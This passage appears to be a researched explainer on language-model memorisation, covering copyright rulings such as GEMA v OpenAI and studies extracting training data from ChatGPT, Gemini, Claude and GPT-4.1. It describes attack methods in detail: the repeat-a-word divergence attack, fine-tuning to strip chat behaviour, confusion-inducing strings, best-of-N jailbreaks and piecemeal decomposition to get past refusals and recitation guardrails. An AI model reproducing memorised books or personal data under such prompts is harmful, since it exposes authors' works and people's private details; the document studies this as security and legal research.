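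The tenfold figure depends on what counts as memorised. The researchers chose their embedding threshold, 0.95, by looking at examples, and a high score means two texts have similar content. School sums often resemble each other because their authors follow the same patterns, so some of the matches may not be copies. The broader measure still suits the researchers' purpose, which was to find out whether a competitor could obtain valuable training data from a model. They trained another model on the extracted text and recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance. A sum with different wrong answers is just as useful for that purpose, but a telephone number with one different digit is useless to somebody who wants to call its owner, even though the two numbers might have nearly identical embeddings.

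Similarity in meaning does not always indicate memorisation. If a chatbot writes a story with the same events as a well-known novel but no sentence in common, an embedding model may give the pair a high similarity score, and the novel's owner may even have a copyright claim. But the chatbot could have learned the plot from reviews and study guides, so the story alone is not evidence that it memorised any of the novel's text.

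Chen and Shokri also consider only exact text, but they measure how close a model is to having memorised it. They give the model the true text up to each point in a continuation and count how often its most probable next token is wrong. In their example, a training document gives Alice's identity number as 123 456 789. Given the prompt "Alice's ID is", a model that always picks its most probable next token produces nine zeros, which looks safe. But when the model is given the correct preceding digits, its first choice is wrong only at the 1 and the 7. If an attacker corrects those two digits, the model supplies the other seven.

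They report that about 90 per cent of training sequences are partially memorised in this sense. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because their definition sets no upper limit on the number of corrections, so a ten-token continuation with eight errors would count. A model will also predict some tokens correctly in text it has never seen, such as "York" after "New".

Their extraction experiment is better evidence of a risk. They compared each possible token's probability under the model with its probability under a reference model, and favoured tokens that were unusually likely under the first. This recovered some ten-token continuations that the model gets wrong in one or two places if it always picks the most likely token. However, the method needs token probabilities, which are unavailable for some of the newest commercial models.

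### The dispute over copies in the weights

Courts have to decide whether a model that has memorised a song contains a copy of it. If it does, a company may infringe copyright just by storing or distributing the model, even if a guardrail blocks every answer that would reproduce the song. TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization*, which is sceptical of this argument, calls memorisation the most important recent legal battleground. It explains that if training turns out to be lawful, copyright owners' next best argument is that the trained model is itself an infringing copy.

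The leading case in Europe is GEMA v OpenAI. GEMA, which represents composers, songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued over the lyrics of nine German songs. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training (Klos, 2025, *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*), and the question was whether the models had memorised them.

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. According to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form. The models store the lyrics as probability values rather than plain text, but the court considered this irrelevant because the lyrics can be retrieved. EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that this exception covers preparing training data (Meese,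 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*), but held that it does not cover memorisation in the model. OpenAI appealed, and in September 2026 the case was still pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

A critic of the ruling argues in Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* that all the evidence concerned what users could get ChatGPT to write, and that the court relied on assumptions about what this reveals about the weights. This describes the evidence fairly, but the court's inference is sound if the prompts did not supply the lyrics. If a user gives a model only a song's title and it prints the lyrics without searching the web, the lyrics must have come from its weights.

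Hayes and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, wrote that a model does not contain "bitwise or code-wise copies" of its training data. They used "memorisation" to mean only that somebody can induce the model to generate very close copies of some training examples. A year later, Barbero and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, took no position on whether a model contains bitwise or code-wise copies.

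This does not contradict the Munich court, which accepted that the weights hold no plain copy. A. Feder Cooper, a co-author of the paper by Hayes and colleagues, argued in the same year with the law professor James Grimmelmann that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it under US copyright law. The two views are consistent, because a search through the weights for the text of a song would find nothing, but the right prompt would still produce the text. The remaining disagreement is about what the law should count as a copy.

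The Munich court applied its reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, which sells an AI music generator. Suno argued that its weights reflect only general patterns. The court compared the weights to MP3 and JPEG files, which also discard detail, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*. The comparison is imperfect, since an MP3 file plays the same song every time. GEMA entered some of its prompts more than 100 times, but the court did not think this made GEMA responsible for the results, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). That judgment was also open to appeal.

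In November 2025, an English court reached the opposite conclusion about a different model, the image generator Stable Diffusion. In a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images, it held that the model was not an infringing copy because its weights do not store the protected works, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*.

Two US rulings in June 2025 decided less about the weights. In Bartz v Anthropic, the judge assumed that the models had kept compressed copies of books, but held that training them was fair use, a US exception to copyright. In Kadrey v Meta, the judge also ruled for the AI company, and noted that Meta's models reproduced no more than about 50 words of any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract them. Reed Smith reports that the Munich court distinguished both cases from Suno's because the US authors had not shown that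 the models' answers closely resembled their books.

The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon, although it is considering Like Company v Google, a Hungarian publisher's case over Google's Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, Maciej Szpunar advises the court to declare the questions about training inadmissible, partly because nothing suggests that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles. He discusses those questions anyway but calls some of his views on them provisional. His advice does not bind the court.

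## Extraction by making a chat model lose its conversational behaviour

An outsider can fairly easily make a model output its training data if the model has only had pre-training. Nasr and colleagues prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and had each model generate a billion tokens. Depending on the model, between 0.16 and 1.44 per cent of those tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens that appear word for word in the training data. Each model produced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token sequences from that data. When Carlini and colleagues extracted text from GPT-2 in 2021, they confirmed only about 600 passages, largely because they had to check each one by hand with a web search.

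### Why chat training seemed to stop extraction

As the passage about the BBC showed, a chat model may answer or refuse where a pre-trained model would simply continue the text. To measure how much this reduces extraction, Nasr and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, to write out five random tokens and continue. In one case it produced the tokens followed by an offer of help. Of the 50 million tokens it generated, only 0.02 per cent, or about 10,000, belonged to passages of 50 or more tokens copied from the researchers' nine-terabyte collection of web text. That amounts to at most 200 separate passages.

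Even OPT 1.3B, a small and fairly weak open model, scored higher than the chat model, at 0.031 per cent. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a sibling model that follows instructions but does not hold conversations, scored 0.85 per cent, about 40 times as much as the chat model. Either the chat model had memorised very little, or it had memorised a great deal and its chat training kept it from repeating the text. Nasr and colleagues doubted the first explanation, because larger models generally memorise more and this one seemed too capable to be small.

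### The word-repetition experiment

The researchers accidentally found a way to settle the question. On 11 July 2023, while working on another paper, Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT sometimes behaved strangely when a prompt repeated a word several times. On 31 July, his team found that some of the strange output matched text in the Pile word for word. Several other people described the behaviour online in early August without realising that the model was reproducing its training data.

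The team then asked ChatGPT many times to repeat a single word forever. It typically wrote the word several hundred times and then began to write something else. The researchers call this lapse from trained conversational behaviour into free-running text "divergence". Most of the text was nonsense, but a small part was memorised word for word from the web.

To find that part, a program discarded the repeated words and looked up the rest in the nine-terabyte collection, which combined four public sets of training data. The program used a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the collection in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so it could find a passage much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. To choose the threshold, the researchers checked how much recent news articles overlapped with older text by chance. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap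 longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to 50 to be safe.

With $200 worth of queries, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 different memorised passages. The later conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), put the number at 27,171. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, ran to over 4,000 characters. Others included complete poems, paragraphs from novels, computer code, the abstract of an article in *Nature* and a Bitcoin address. About 3 per cent of the generated tokens belonged to copied passages, 150 times the rate in the first test.

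To see how much their collection missed, the researchers searched Google by hand for text from 494 outputs and found copied passages in 150 of them. Using their own collection, they had found copied passages in only 70 of the 494.

There was also much more left to extract. Over 93 per cent of the passages came out only once, about 4 per cent came out twice, and the rest a handful of times. A statistical rule named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next find will be new:

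$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{\text{passages found exactly once}}{\text{all finds, including repeats}}$$

If 93 of 100 different passages came out once, 4 came out twice and 3 came out four times each on average, there would be 93 + 8 + 12 = 113 finds in total. The chance that the next find would be new would then be about 93 in 113, or 82 per cent. From such frequencies the researchers estimated that ChatGPT had memorised at least 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. They thought the real figure was probably in the hundreds of millions, about a gigabyte of text, but that assumes ChatGPT would keep yielding new passages as a much smaller open model did.

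### Personal data and the choice of word

The researchers checked 15,000 outputs for personal information. They used search patterns and a language model to pick out anything that seemed personal, then looked it up in their collection. They found memorised personal information in 16.9 per cent of the outputs, using a broad definition that included names, birthdays, web addresses and social media handles as well as telephone numbers. Some common names may have matched by coincidence, since a collection of that size contains most of them. The 2025 version gives a narrower count, in which an automatic tool found telephone numbers or email addresses in 9.5 per cent of 15,309 outputs. Both figures come from a deliberate attack, so they do not show how often an ordinary conversation would reveal such details.

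The most effective words to repeat produced over 100 times as much memorised text as the least effective. In the 2023 tests, only words that form a single token worked. If a word consisted of several tokens, ChatGPT either kept repeating it correctly or said that the task was not productive.

The researchers could see the effect more clearly in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because OpenAI's interface supplied its token probabilities. After about 250 repetitions of a one-token word, the probability of another repetition fell rapidly from 90 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99 per cent after several thousand repetitions. This was a tendency rather than a strict rule, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis by A. Feder Cooper, who co-wrote the study, describes the results with two or three tokens only as "more variable".

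### OpenAI's response

The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August 2023 and published the study on 28 November, after the customary 90 days. Around that time OpenAI began rejecting prompts that repeated a single token many times. 404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* that ChatGPT had also started flagging requests to repeat a word forever as a breach of OpenAI's terms of service.

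In January 2024 Dropbox told OpenAI that the filter had gaps. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) reports that Dropbox engineers had extracted memorised text from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that OpenAI confirmed the problem and widened the filter within days.

The researchers had expected something like this. In *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, their account for general readers, they distinguish an exploit from the vulnerability it uses. A filter that rejects repeated words blocks one exploit but leaves the vulnerability in place, which is that the model has memorised a lot of text and can lose its conversational behaviour.

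### Asking for the same passages normally

The experiment gave the researchers a list of texts that they knew a commercial chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, had memorised, which outsiders rarely have. They gave the model each of the 1,000 longest passages without its last 50 tokens. It supplied the missing tokens exactly in 3.5 per cent of cases and came close in a further 4 per cent. A tester who relied on this ordinary prompting would have missed more than nine in ten of the passages.

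Given the same openings, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75 per cent of the passages exactly, and 84 per cent with at most five words wrong. The two models were probably fine-tuned differently, so the passages both reproduced almost certainly came from pre-training. Chat training seems to have left the memorised text in place and mostly changed when the model produces it.

The comparison has limits. OpenAI never made public the model from which it built the chat version, so the sibling's 75 per cent is only a rough guide to how that model would have performed. The 1,000 longest passages are also not a representative sample of memorised text. Many are standard documents that appear on thousands of web pages, which the sibling could easily have memorised too.

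*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to reproduce training text from its tendency to do so without an adversarial prompt. The chat model's 3.5 per cent reflects its response to an ordinary request and is little evidence of what it could reproduce. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Aerni and others in which up to 15 per cent of chat models' output on ordinary prompts matched text on the web. That study counted matches of 50 characters, or about a dozen tokens, so common phrases and lines of code could qualify. Its figure is not comparable with the 0.02 per cent for gpt-3.5-turbo, which was based on matches of 50 tokens.

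### Why repetition might end the conversation

Nasr and colleagues did not know why the attack worked, but they suggested that a long run of one word has the same effect as an end-of-document marker. In pre-training, developers join many documents into one long sequence and put this marker, a special token, between them. The text before the marker usually doesn't help predict the text after it, so the model learns to ignore what came earlier. A chat model that did this would ignore the user's request and write as if it were beginning a new web page. OpenAI prevents users from typing the marker itself, but repeating a word might have the same effect.

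The researchers could not inspect ChatGPT's internal state, so they tested the idea on LLaMA 7B, an open model that also diverges. They compared the model's internal state at each repeated token with its state at the special token that begins every sequence. The two states quickly became similar as the repetitions continued, which did not happen with ordinary text. This result fits the hypothesis, but it is only a correlation, and LLaMA 7B did not output any training data when it diverged.

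Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the resemblance to particular parts of several open models. Their explanation depends on attention, the step by which a model combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model assigns weights that add up to 1 to that token and all earlier ones, then takes the weighted average of the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent those tokens.

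Models usually give a very large share of the attention weight to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Its vector adds almost nothing to the weighted average, so it can absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere with little effect on the result. Models write less fluently without it.

To create a sink, the model must detect which token comes first. In Llama 2, the first attention layer does this indirectly. It favours every token other than the current one, but the first token has no earlier tokens, so it can attend only to itself. Its output from that layer therefore differs from the other tokens' outputs. This difference activates one or two neurons in an early layer, which add very large values to the first token's vector, and later layers then give that token most of their attention.

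A long run of the same word defeats this method. In the first layer, identical tokens have the same vector $v$, so if the weights are $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n$, the average is

$$a_1 v + a_2 v + \dots + a_n v = (a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n)\,v = v$$

However the model distributes its attention across the copies of a repeated token, the result is the same as for a token that attends only to itself. Tokens before the run still contribute, but less as the run gets longer. If 20 other tokens precede 980 copies and all receive equal weight, those 20 account for 2 per cent of the average. Yona and colleagues proved that, as the run grows, the last copy becomes indistinguishable from a token on its own. The model then treats the copies as first tokens and turns them into attention sinks.

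The evidence goes beyond correlation. When Yona and colleagues switched off the neurons responsible, the abnormally large values shrank at both the first token and the repeated ones. They found such neurons in versions of Llama 1, 2 and 3 and in Mistral 7B. They wrote a patch that holds the neuron at its normal value after the first token, and in their examples the patched model kept repeating the word as asked. On five standard benchmarks, the patch lowered three models' scores by at most 1.8 percentage points and raised some slightly. They also found sequences without any repetition that activate the same neurons, so filtering out repeated words does not remove the cause.

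The explanation from Yona and colleagues accounts well for divergence but only partly for leaks. Some words do not create sinks in Llama 2 even after many repetitions, and the researchers write that it "remains unclear" how sinks lead to leaked training data. Their example of a leak, from Pythia 12B, is a description of 3D printing that rephrases a web page in the training data. Such a paraphrase fails the 50-token test and is weak evidence of memorisation.

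The two accounts are consistent. If the later layers process the repeated tokens like the start of a sequence, it is not surprising that the model writes as though a new document had begun. How much of that writing is memorised must depend on something else. Nasr and colleagues speculate that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the same text many times. In a set of smaller models, they found that extraction increased with the number of passes over the training text, but OpenAI has not published how it trained gpt-3.5-turbo.

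### Word repetition on other models

Later tests suggest that gpt-3.5-turbo produced an unusually large amount of memorised text after diverging. In the 2025 version, Nasr and colleagues report that all 12 open models they tested diverged, though at very different rates. After diverging, two Pythia models produced memorised text in less than 0.05 per cent of cases, and LLaMA 65B did so in less than 0.14 per cent.

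The same team tried the attack on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which diverged in 44 per cent of 3,750 runs. Copied passages made up 0.35 per cent of the tokens it then produced, and the researchers traced them to 23 documents. The attack failed on GPT-4 in their tests, although Dropbox's variation later succeeded.

Google has since adopted the test for its own models. According to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the Gemini 2.5 models diverged about 59 per cent of the time and the smaller Gemini 2.0 models about 69 per cent, both more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only about 0.2 per cent of the resulting text was memorised, and Google reports finding no personal information in the memorised text. No published word-repetition test appears to cover the leading models of 2026.

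### Training the conversation away

An attacker who can fine-tune a chat model can extract training data without first making the model diverge. OpenAI let customers fine-tune gpt-3.5-turbo and gave Nasr and colleagues limited access to fine-tune GPT-4. They used 1,000 examples in which the prompt was a few words of a document and the reply was the full document. This taught the models to continue text again, as they had in pre-training. The researchers then prompted the models with random snippets from Wikipedia and excluded any output that came from the fine-tuning examples.

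The table shows the percentage of generated tokens that belonged to copied passages. The examples came either from the Pile or from passages the team had already extracted from ChatGPT.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Examples from the Pile | Examples extracted from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08 | 4.27 | 16.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 4.80 | 11.35 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.44 |

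The 16.87 per cent for GPT-3.5 is a share of tokens and is unrelated to the 16.9 per cent of outputs that contained personal information in 2023. The fine-tuned models hardly ever produced telephone numbers or email addresses. The experiments cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4.

Fine-tuning also let the researchers choose what to extract. Given the opening of a passage the chat model was known to have memorised, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reproduced the next 50 tokens over 75 per cent of the time. It did so for about 4 per cent of excerpts from published books, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of those books were in the training data.

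Meta released Llama 2 both with and without chat training, so the two versions can be compared, which is not possible with OpenAI's models. The version without chat training scored 4.11 per cent. Fine-tuning the chat version closed only part of the gap between their scores, so a fine-tuning attack can still underestimate what a model has memorised. An ordinary chatbot user cannot carry out the attack, since it requires access to a company's fine-tuning service or to the model's weights. But filtering prompts does not prevent it, and the researchers expected it to be harder to fix than the word-repetition attack.

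### Recitation after a spike in uncertainty

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for a sign that distinguishes recitation from other kinds of divergence. They measured the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token, which expresses how uncertain the model is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

In the earlier example of the shop's opening time, the entropy is 1.20 bits at temperature 1 and 0.64 at temperature 0.5, where "nine" is much more likely. It would be 1.58 if all three words were equally likely, and zero if one were certain.

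Ko and colleagues gave 500 prompts to Llama 2 70B, asking it to repeat a token, and it diverged on 78 per cent of them. When it recited training data, a sustained spike in entropy came first. Entropy sometimes also rose when the model produced nonsense or plain repetition, but usually less and for a shorter time. They conclude that the spike is necessary for recitation but not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary seems to rest on few cases, because in their main comparison word repetition produced an exact 50-token match in only one of this model's 500 outputs.

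They then tried to cause the spike directly with confusion-inducing attacks, which use a program to search for short strings of tokens that keep the model as uncertain as possible. On Llama 2 70B, 22.2 per cent of the 500 outputs contained an exact match of at least 50 tokens with public training data. The figures were 16.0 per cent for Llama 1 65B and 6.0 per cent for OLMo 7B. These models had no chat training, and much of the effect did not depend on the search. On Llama 2 70B, snippets from Wikipedia gave 8.6 per cent and strings of random tokens 10.8 per cent, so maximising uncertainty roughly doubled the rate.

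Chat models were more resistant. The extraction rate on Llama 3-Instruct 70B was 18.8 per cent when up to ten wrong tokens in 50 were allowed, and 6.0 per cent for exact matches. The researchers first had to fine-tune the model on questions paired with the wrong answers, and they left out the markers that normally divide a conversation into turns.

The parts of the method were tested separately on Llama 2-Chat 70B. Without fine-tuning, the optimised strings produced exact matches in 1.2 per cent of outputs, no more than random tokens did. With fine-tuning, random tokens produced them in 2.4 per cent and optimised strings in 3.0 per cent, a difference of three outputs in 500. Most of the gain for this chat model therefore came from the fine-tuning, and the evidence that confusion itself makes models output memorised text comes mainly from models without chat training.

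All of these results and the experiments on attention sinks concern open models. The search for confusing strings requires a model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Google do not release for their leading models. Ko and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead combine random tokens with a company's fine-tuning service, but they did not test this.

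## Extraction by asking a chat model to continue a known text

The word-repetition attack doesn't let an attacker choose which memorised text comes out. Someone who wants a particular work can instead give the model the work's opening and ask for the rest. Nasr and colleagues had little success with this on gpt-3.5-turbo, which exactly completed only 3.5 per cent of the memorised passages they tried. Two years later, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues at Stanford and Yale had much more success with four newer commercial models. They report in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026) that all four continued a famous novel for hundreds or thousands of words, and that one reproduced whole books almost word for word.

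The team tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 between mid-August and mid-September 2025. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the results are evidence about the method rather than today's products. The team chose 13 books, 11 of them under copyright in the United States and all published long before the models' training ended. Most were chosen from books that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, was already known to have memorised heavily.

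### The two phases

In the first phase, the researchers tested whether a model would continue the book at all. They gave the model a short piece of the opening, asked it to go on, and scored the answer from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the true continuation. A model that scored at least 0.6 moved on to the next phase.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers used a jailbreak called best-of-N, in which a program makes many versions of a request with small random changes to its form and keeps the one that gets the best answer. With a limit of 10,000 versions per book, the best answer for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came on attempt 258 for Claude and attempt 5,179 for GPT-4.1. The number varied between books. Claude needed six attempts for half of the books, while GPT-4.1 needed five for *The Great Gatsby*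 and 9,949 for *The Hunger Games*.

In the second phase, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue. They supplied no more of the book, so the model had only the opening and its own output to work from. The run ended when the model refused or wrote something like "THE END", or when the researchers reached a set number of requests.

The researchers did not need a perfect copy of a novel, which would require the model to get about 100,000 tokens right in a row. That is very unlikely even if each token is highly probable. After getting a word wrong, the model can still return to the original text because its context contains pages of nearly correct text.

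The companies' safeguards interfered at first. Google's interface sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to a page about its guardrail against reciting copyrighted material, and early runs with Claude ended in refusals. The researchers avoided most of these interruptions by adjusting the settings and the form of the requests separately for each model. They could often send a model hundreds of requests to continue without triggering a guardrail.

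### Measuring near-verbatim recall

The usual test of 50 exactly matching tokens doesn't suit a whole book, because one changed comma would break a match that a reader would call a copy. Ahmed and colleagues therefore measure near-verbatim recall:

$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{\text{matching words in long, nearly exact blocks}}{\text{words in the whole book}}$$

A program first finds every stretch of words that the book and the output share, in the same order. It joins stretches separated by at most two words and discards any block shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and discards any shorter than 100 words. In both rounds, the gap must be about the same length in the book and the output.

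Suppose the book is a 1,000-word story. The model reproduces 60 words exactly, changes one, reproduces the next 50, changes eight, and reproduces the next 40. Much later it reproduces another 70. The first round joins the 60 and the 50 into a block of 110, and the second adds the 40, which makes 150 because the nine changed words do not count. The program discards the last 70 words because they fall short of the 100-word minimum. Near-verbatim recall is therefore 150 divided by 1,000, or 15 per cent, although the model reproduced 220 words exactly.

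The measure is deliberately strict. It misses passages that come out in the wrong order, and it counts a passage only once however often the model repeats it. It also excludes imitation, such as the scenes GPT-4.1 wrote when continuing *A Game of Thrones*, which had the same characters and events as the book but in different words.

The control for the first phase was *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel by Gareth Brown published on 31 July 2025, months after the latest training data used for any of the four models. All four failed to continue it. One novel is a small control group, but the matches from the other books are too long to be plausibly explained by chance. The longest nearly exact block, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 9,070 words.

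Extraction also failed with all four models on *The Duchess War*, a romance novel in Books3, a collection of pirated books often used for training. A book can evidently be in a common training collection without being easy to extract.

### What came out, and at what price

The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the second phase.

| Model | Attempts in the first phase | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block (words) | Requests to continue | Cost |
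|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No jailbreak | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No jailbreak | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

The paper's appendix lists slightly lower recall for this book (92.3, 74.0, 69.0 and 3.9 per cent), but the difference does not affect the argument.

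Extracting text from Claude was expensive because every request to continue included the text so far. The researchers sent it about 29 million tokens in total and received 118,000 in return. Extraction from GPT-4.1 cost little because the model soon refused to continue.

Gemini's $2.44 is a little misleading because it covers a single run, with settings the researchers had found by trying nine combinations. All their second-phase runs with Gemini on this book cost $171.26. Someone would pay the lower price only if they already knew good settings.

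Extraction also recovered an unusually large share of *Harry Potter*. Of the 41 second-phase runs on other books, 34 recovered about 10 per cent or less. Most of the exceptions came from Claude, which reproduced more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, 70 per cent of *The Hobbit*, and about a third each of *The Hunger Games* and a later *Harry Potter* book. Gemini never exceeded 10 per cent on any other book. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. Grok reproduced 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones*, which is about 3,700 words.

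Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking. They mostly report the single run that extracted the most text, with different settings for each model, and they used the jailbreak on only two of the four. Claude's high score does not show that it had memorised more than Gemini, which might have produced more text with another procedure. The sample is also small and consists mostly of books chosen because another model had memorised them, so it can't show how much of an average book a chatbot would reproduce. The experiment does show that text could be extracted on this scale from products whose makers had tried to prevent it.

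### GPT-4.1's changing refusals

GPT-4.1 reproduced much of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, then generated a message that the chapter was over and refused to continue, so its 4.0 per cent result does not mean that its safeguards prevented extraction. Across all the books in the main experiments, every GPT-4.1 run ended in a refusal, and all the text extracted from the model came from first chapters.

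GPT-4.1's refusals were inconsistent. It could refuse a request and later grant the identical one. Often a prompt failed repeatedly and then succeeded after a few more tries.

This is more surprising than the success of best-of-N, a jailbreak that changes the prompt on each attempt, so it is natural that some attempts work and others don't. Here the researchers kept the wording the same and set the temperature to zero, which should make the answers repeatable. Something in OpenAI's system must have differed between the two requests. The model may have computed slightly different probabilities, a guardrail outside the model may have produced a different result, or OpenAI may have changed the system in the meantime. An outsider who sees only the answers can't tell which of these happened.

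The researchers used this inconsistency in a second experiment. They started afresh at the beginning of each chapter and tried again after refusals, and they extracted more text. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the researchers now supplied the first sentence of every chapter and made many more requests. But the second set shows that GPT-4.1 had memorised more of the book than the first procedure extracted before the refusal after chapter one. All the second-phase work with GPT-4.1 on *Harry Potter* cost at most $22.36.

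The results depended on the product as well as the model. In an early trial through ChatGPT's website, the researchers extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they could not reliably do through OpenAI's API. They did not study the website systematically, but this anecdote suggests that their figures may understate what an ordinary chatbot user could have extracted, and that a company that tests only its API may miss leaks in its consumer product.

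### Extraction with access to the weights

Some of the same researchers had already extracted books from open-weight models, which anybody can download. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Lemley, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that even the largest of these models had not memorised most books, in whole or in part. However, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *Harry Potter* and *1984*. The team's later summary, *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), covers 200 books and again finds that memorisation varies enormously between models and between books. An average over all the training data would hide this variation, so it would be of little use to an author who wants to know about one novel.

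According to The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), researchers gave Llama only the first few tokens of *Harry Potter* and kept feeding its output back in. Llama produced the entire book except for a few short sentences. When they gave it the first sentence of Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations", it reproduced more than 10,000 words, about two-thirds of the essay.

The researchers had the model's weights, so they could use beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step and compares their total probabilities later. In the earlier example with tokens A and B, beam search with two candidates would have kept B as well as A and found the more probable pair. Beam search makes no random draws, so the researchers could repeat the extraction and get the same book. The companies' interfaces don't offer it for their chat models, which is one reason the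 copies from Claude and Gemini contain more errors.

Researchers with access to the weights can also calculate how likely a model is to produce a passage, without waiting for it to appear. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* reports that Llama 2 70B reproduced 7.24 per cent of the tested passages from *The Great Gatsby* exactly when it always chose the most likely next token. The figure rose to 20.91 per cent when the researchers used the model's probabilities to count the passages it had a meaningful chance of producing.

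Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce more of the text it has memorised. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 study, fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o on examples in which the prompt summarised part of a plot and the reply was the corresponding passage. The models then reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning examples. Like the fine-tuning attack on GPT-3.5, this requires more access than a chatbot user has.

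### News articles and piecemeal requests

The *New York Times* prompted a chat model with the openings of its articles before anyone tried the method on whole novels. When it sued OpenAI in December 2023, it attached a 127-page exhibit of articles that GPT-4 had reproduced in large part after receiving their opening sentences, according to Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* These prompts gave the model a larger share of the original text than Ahmed and colleagues' prompts did, because a few sentences make up much more of a news article than of a novel.

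In extraction by decomposition, an attacker asks a series of small questions, each about a fragment of the text, and puts the answers together. A safeguard that would block a request for the full article may allow a request for one sentence, and refusing one fragment does not protect the others. Similarly, in the chapter-by-chapter experiment on GPT-4.1, a refusal in one chapter no longer ended the extraction of the book.

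### Whether it matters in practice

Lemley, Cooper and their co-authors concede that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book" than extracting it from a model, even an open one, where extraction costs much less. Extracting *Harry Potter* from Claude cost $119.97 and produced a text with errors, and Claude's version of *The Great Gatsby* repeated long passages.

OpenAI made a related argument against the *Times*. According to The Atlantic, the company accused the newspaper of using "deceptive prompts" and of supplying parts of the articles. It also said that "normal people" do not use its products this way and called such copying a rare bug. None of the AI companies in the article, including the makers of all four models, agreed to be interviewed about the new results.

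Court filings from September 2026 support the claim that ordinary users rarely see such copies. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining regurgitation* that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of word-for-word reproduction, or 0.00012 per cent. The publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates, and the longest passages were 29 and 43 words. At the rate OpenAI's expert found, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 such cases, nearly all short.

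Microsoft has similar figures for its Copilot chatbot. *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 24 responses in 8.2 million conversations shared at least 30 words with one of the books in the case. Microsoft argues that this is especially reassuring because the conversations were selected for mentioning the publishers' websites, which made copying more likely. The argument is reasonable for news but not for novels, since people who mention a newspaper's website are not especially likely to be discussing fiction.

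The count for news was much higher. An expert for the publishers found 59,545 conversations that shared at least 16 words with articles used to ground Copilot's answers. Copilot grounds an answer by looking up an article and putting it into the model's context, so much of this overlap may not come from memorisation. A 16-word match can also be an ordinary quotation.

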